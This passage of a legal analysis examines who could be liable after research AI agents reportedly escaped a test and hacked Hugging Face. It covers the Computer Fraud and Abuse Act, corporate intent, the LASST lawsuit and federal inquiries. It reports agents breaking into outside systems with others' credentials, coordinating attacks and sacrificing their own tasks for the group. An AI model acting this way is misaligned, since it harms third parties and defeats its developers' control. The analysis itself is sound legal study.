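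Under the liability rule that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, Hugging Face could sue OpenAI if the agents were not law-following, broke a law that applied to them and caused harm. Hugging Face would have much better evidence that the agents were generally not law-following than the retired teacher, who had only one fraudulent email. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents using the message board before the attack quickly joined in.

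OpenAI could reply that the agents in the attack were not the agent it sells. In experiments after the attack, it found that giving the agents the instructions and software used in its products could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the test by a factor of more than 100. The same model might therefore be law-following in a product but not in a test, and a court would have to decide which setup counted as "the agent". The duties that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest for people who deploy agents would also fit this case badly, because OpenAI never released the research model. Their proposed duty on developers to take reasonable care would fit better.

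It is also hard to say how many agents broke the law. Arbel and colleagues would treat copies that share a goal as one agent. Some of the attackers fit this description, since they gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the group. One of them wrote, "Sacrifice rational." But others argued over shared equipment or kept working on their own tasks. As in the price-fixing case, the number of agents could matter for a charge of conspiracy. It would matter less for punishment, because OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July and a court could have done little more to the model.

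### If the agents were persons or worked through companies

If the agents were legal persons, Hugging Face could sue them. The Act lets people who suffer damage or loss from a violation sue the violator, usually only if they lost at least $5,000 in a year. But the agents owned nothing, so Hugging Face could not collect any judgment it won.

If the agents had been housed in A-corps, the registered companies proposed by Arbel and colleagues, Hugging Face would have had some money to collect. But an A-corp would be liable only for what its agents did under its own digital credentials, and these agents broke in with other people's. Hugging Face would have had to trace the agents some other way, and would then be suing OpenAI, which it could do without the A-corp.

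The agents did run into a problem that A-corps are meant to solve. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another, and some agents started signing their messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 posted public keys so that the others could check who was writing. With the keys, the agents could tell which messages came from the same sender, but they could not connect any sender to an owner or a bank account.

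### Did OpenAI break the law itself?

Nobody disputes that OpenAI built and ran the agents. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that experts see the company that created an agent as the most obvious defendant in a civil lawsuit. The difficulty is intent. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, say the attack raises the question of whether a company could be liable under the Act when the "actor" is an autonomous AI agent. They wrote after Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three organisations' systems during tests.

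Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Act, and how the attack differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers and crashed many of them. He had not meant to cause damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers without permission. OpenAI meant its agents to enter only the test's targets. If Morris had run his worm on a closed network and it had got out by itself, he would have had a much better defence.

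A prosecutor could try to establish OpenAI's state of mind by combining what its employees knew. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to treat the sum of the employees' knowledge as the bank's own. On that approach, OpenAI knew before 11 July that its agents exchanged messages, had reached the internet and had taken over an internal server. But that combined knowledge does not include a plan to enter Hugging Face, and courts are more reluctant to use this method to establish a company's intention than its knowledge.

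To convict OpenAI, a court would have to attribute the agents' intent to the company as well as their acts, and nothing in the Act requires that. OpenAI therefore probably did not commit the federal crime, even if it was careless. Mishcon de Reya sees a similar gap in British law and asks whether it should be an offence to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly.

Hugging Face could instead sue OpenAI for ordinary negligence, without having to show that the agents broke any law. The warnings in May, June and July would be strong evidence. Hugging Face could not bring this claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which rules out suits for negligently designed software. It seems unlikely to sue at all. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that Hugging Face indicated it would not take legal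 action, and that Nvidia had agreed to buy it.

### The lawsuit and the inquiries

Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it first noticed the intrusion, according to the legal news site Above the Law. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone as of early October 2026. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed the first lawsuit on 29 September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

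According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST claims that OpenAI violated California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing someone or something to access them. LASST also relies on a state law, in effect since January 2026, under which a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

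The new law would stop OpenAI from arguing as Air Canada did about its chatbot, but LASST would still have to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. The company could still say that it did not know what its agents were doing, because that does not blame the agents. LASST's best answer is probably the series of warnings. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST also alleges that OpenAI disabled its safeguards and then supervised the agents poorly, but this sounds more like negligence than knowledge.

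A recent case about AI agents may not help either side much. On 5 August, a federal appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that Perplexity's agents had violated the federal Act by secretly entering customers' private accounts. But those agents were working for human users, as Independent Tribune points out, and the people whose credentials OpenAI's agents found online had not asked OpenAI's agents to do anything.

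Another problem for LASST is that it was not itself hacked. It is suing under California's unfair competition law, which requires a plaintiff to have lost money or property. LASST says it spent staff time and resources on the incident, which could be enough. In a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can sometimes sue on this basis if it was responding to a threat to its existing mission.

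Two federal inquiries may avoid some of these difficulties. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the attack, and he does not need to show that anyone committed a crime. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency is looking into several AI companies, including OpenAI. The Commission can act against unfair business practices without proving intent. Its inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so it may be about something else.

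OpenAI's agents have also reportedly got into US government websites during tests. The federal Act makes it a separate offence to enter the government's non-public computers, even if the intruder obtains no information. A government agency can also sue under the Act if it suffers a loss. But the offence requires someone to access the computer intentionally, so the government would have the same trouble as Hugging Face connecting the agents' intent to OpenAI.

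LASST wants an injunction to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission, not a conviction. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) focuses on this request. If the court grants the injunction, OpenAI itself will have a duty to keep its agents out, and a judge could punish the company for disobeying the order without deciding whether an AI agent can break the law.
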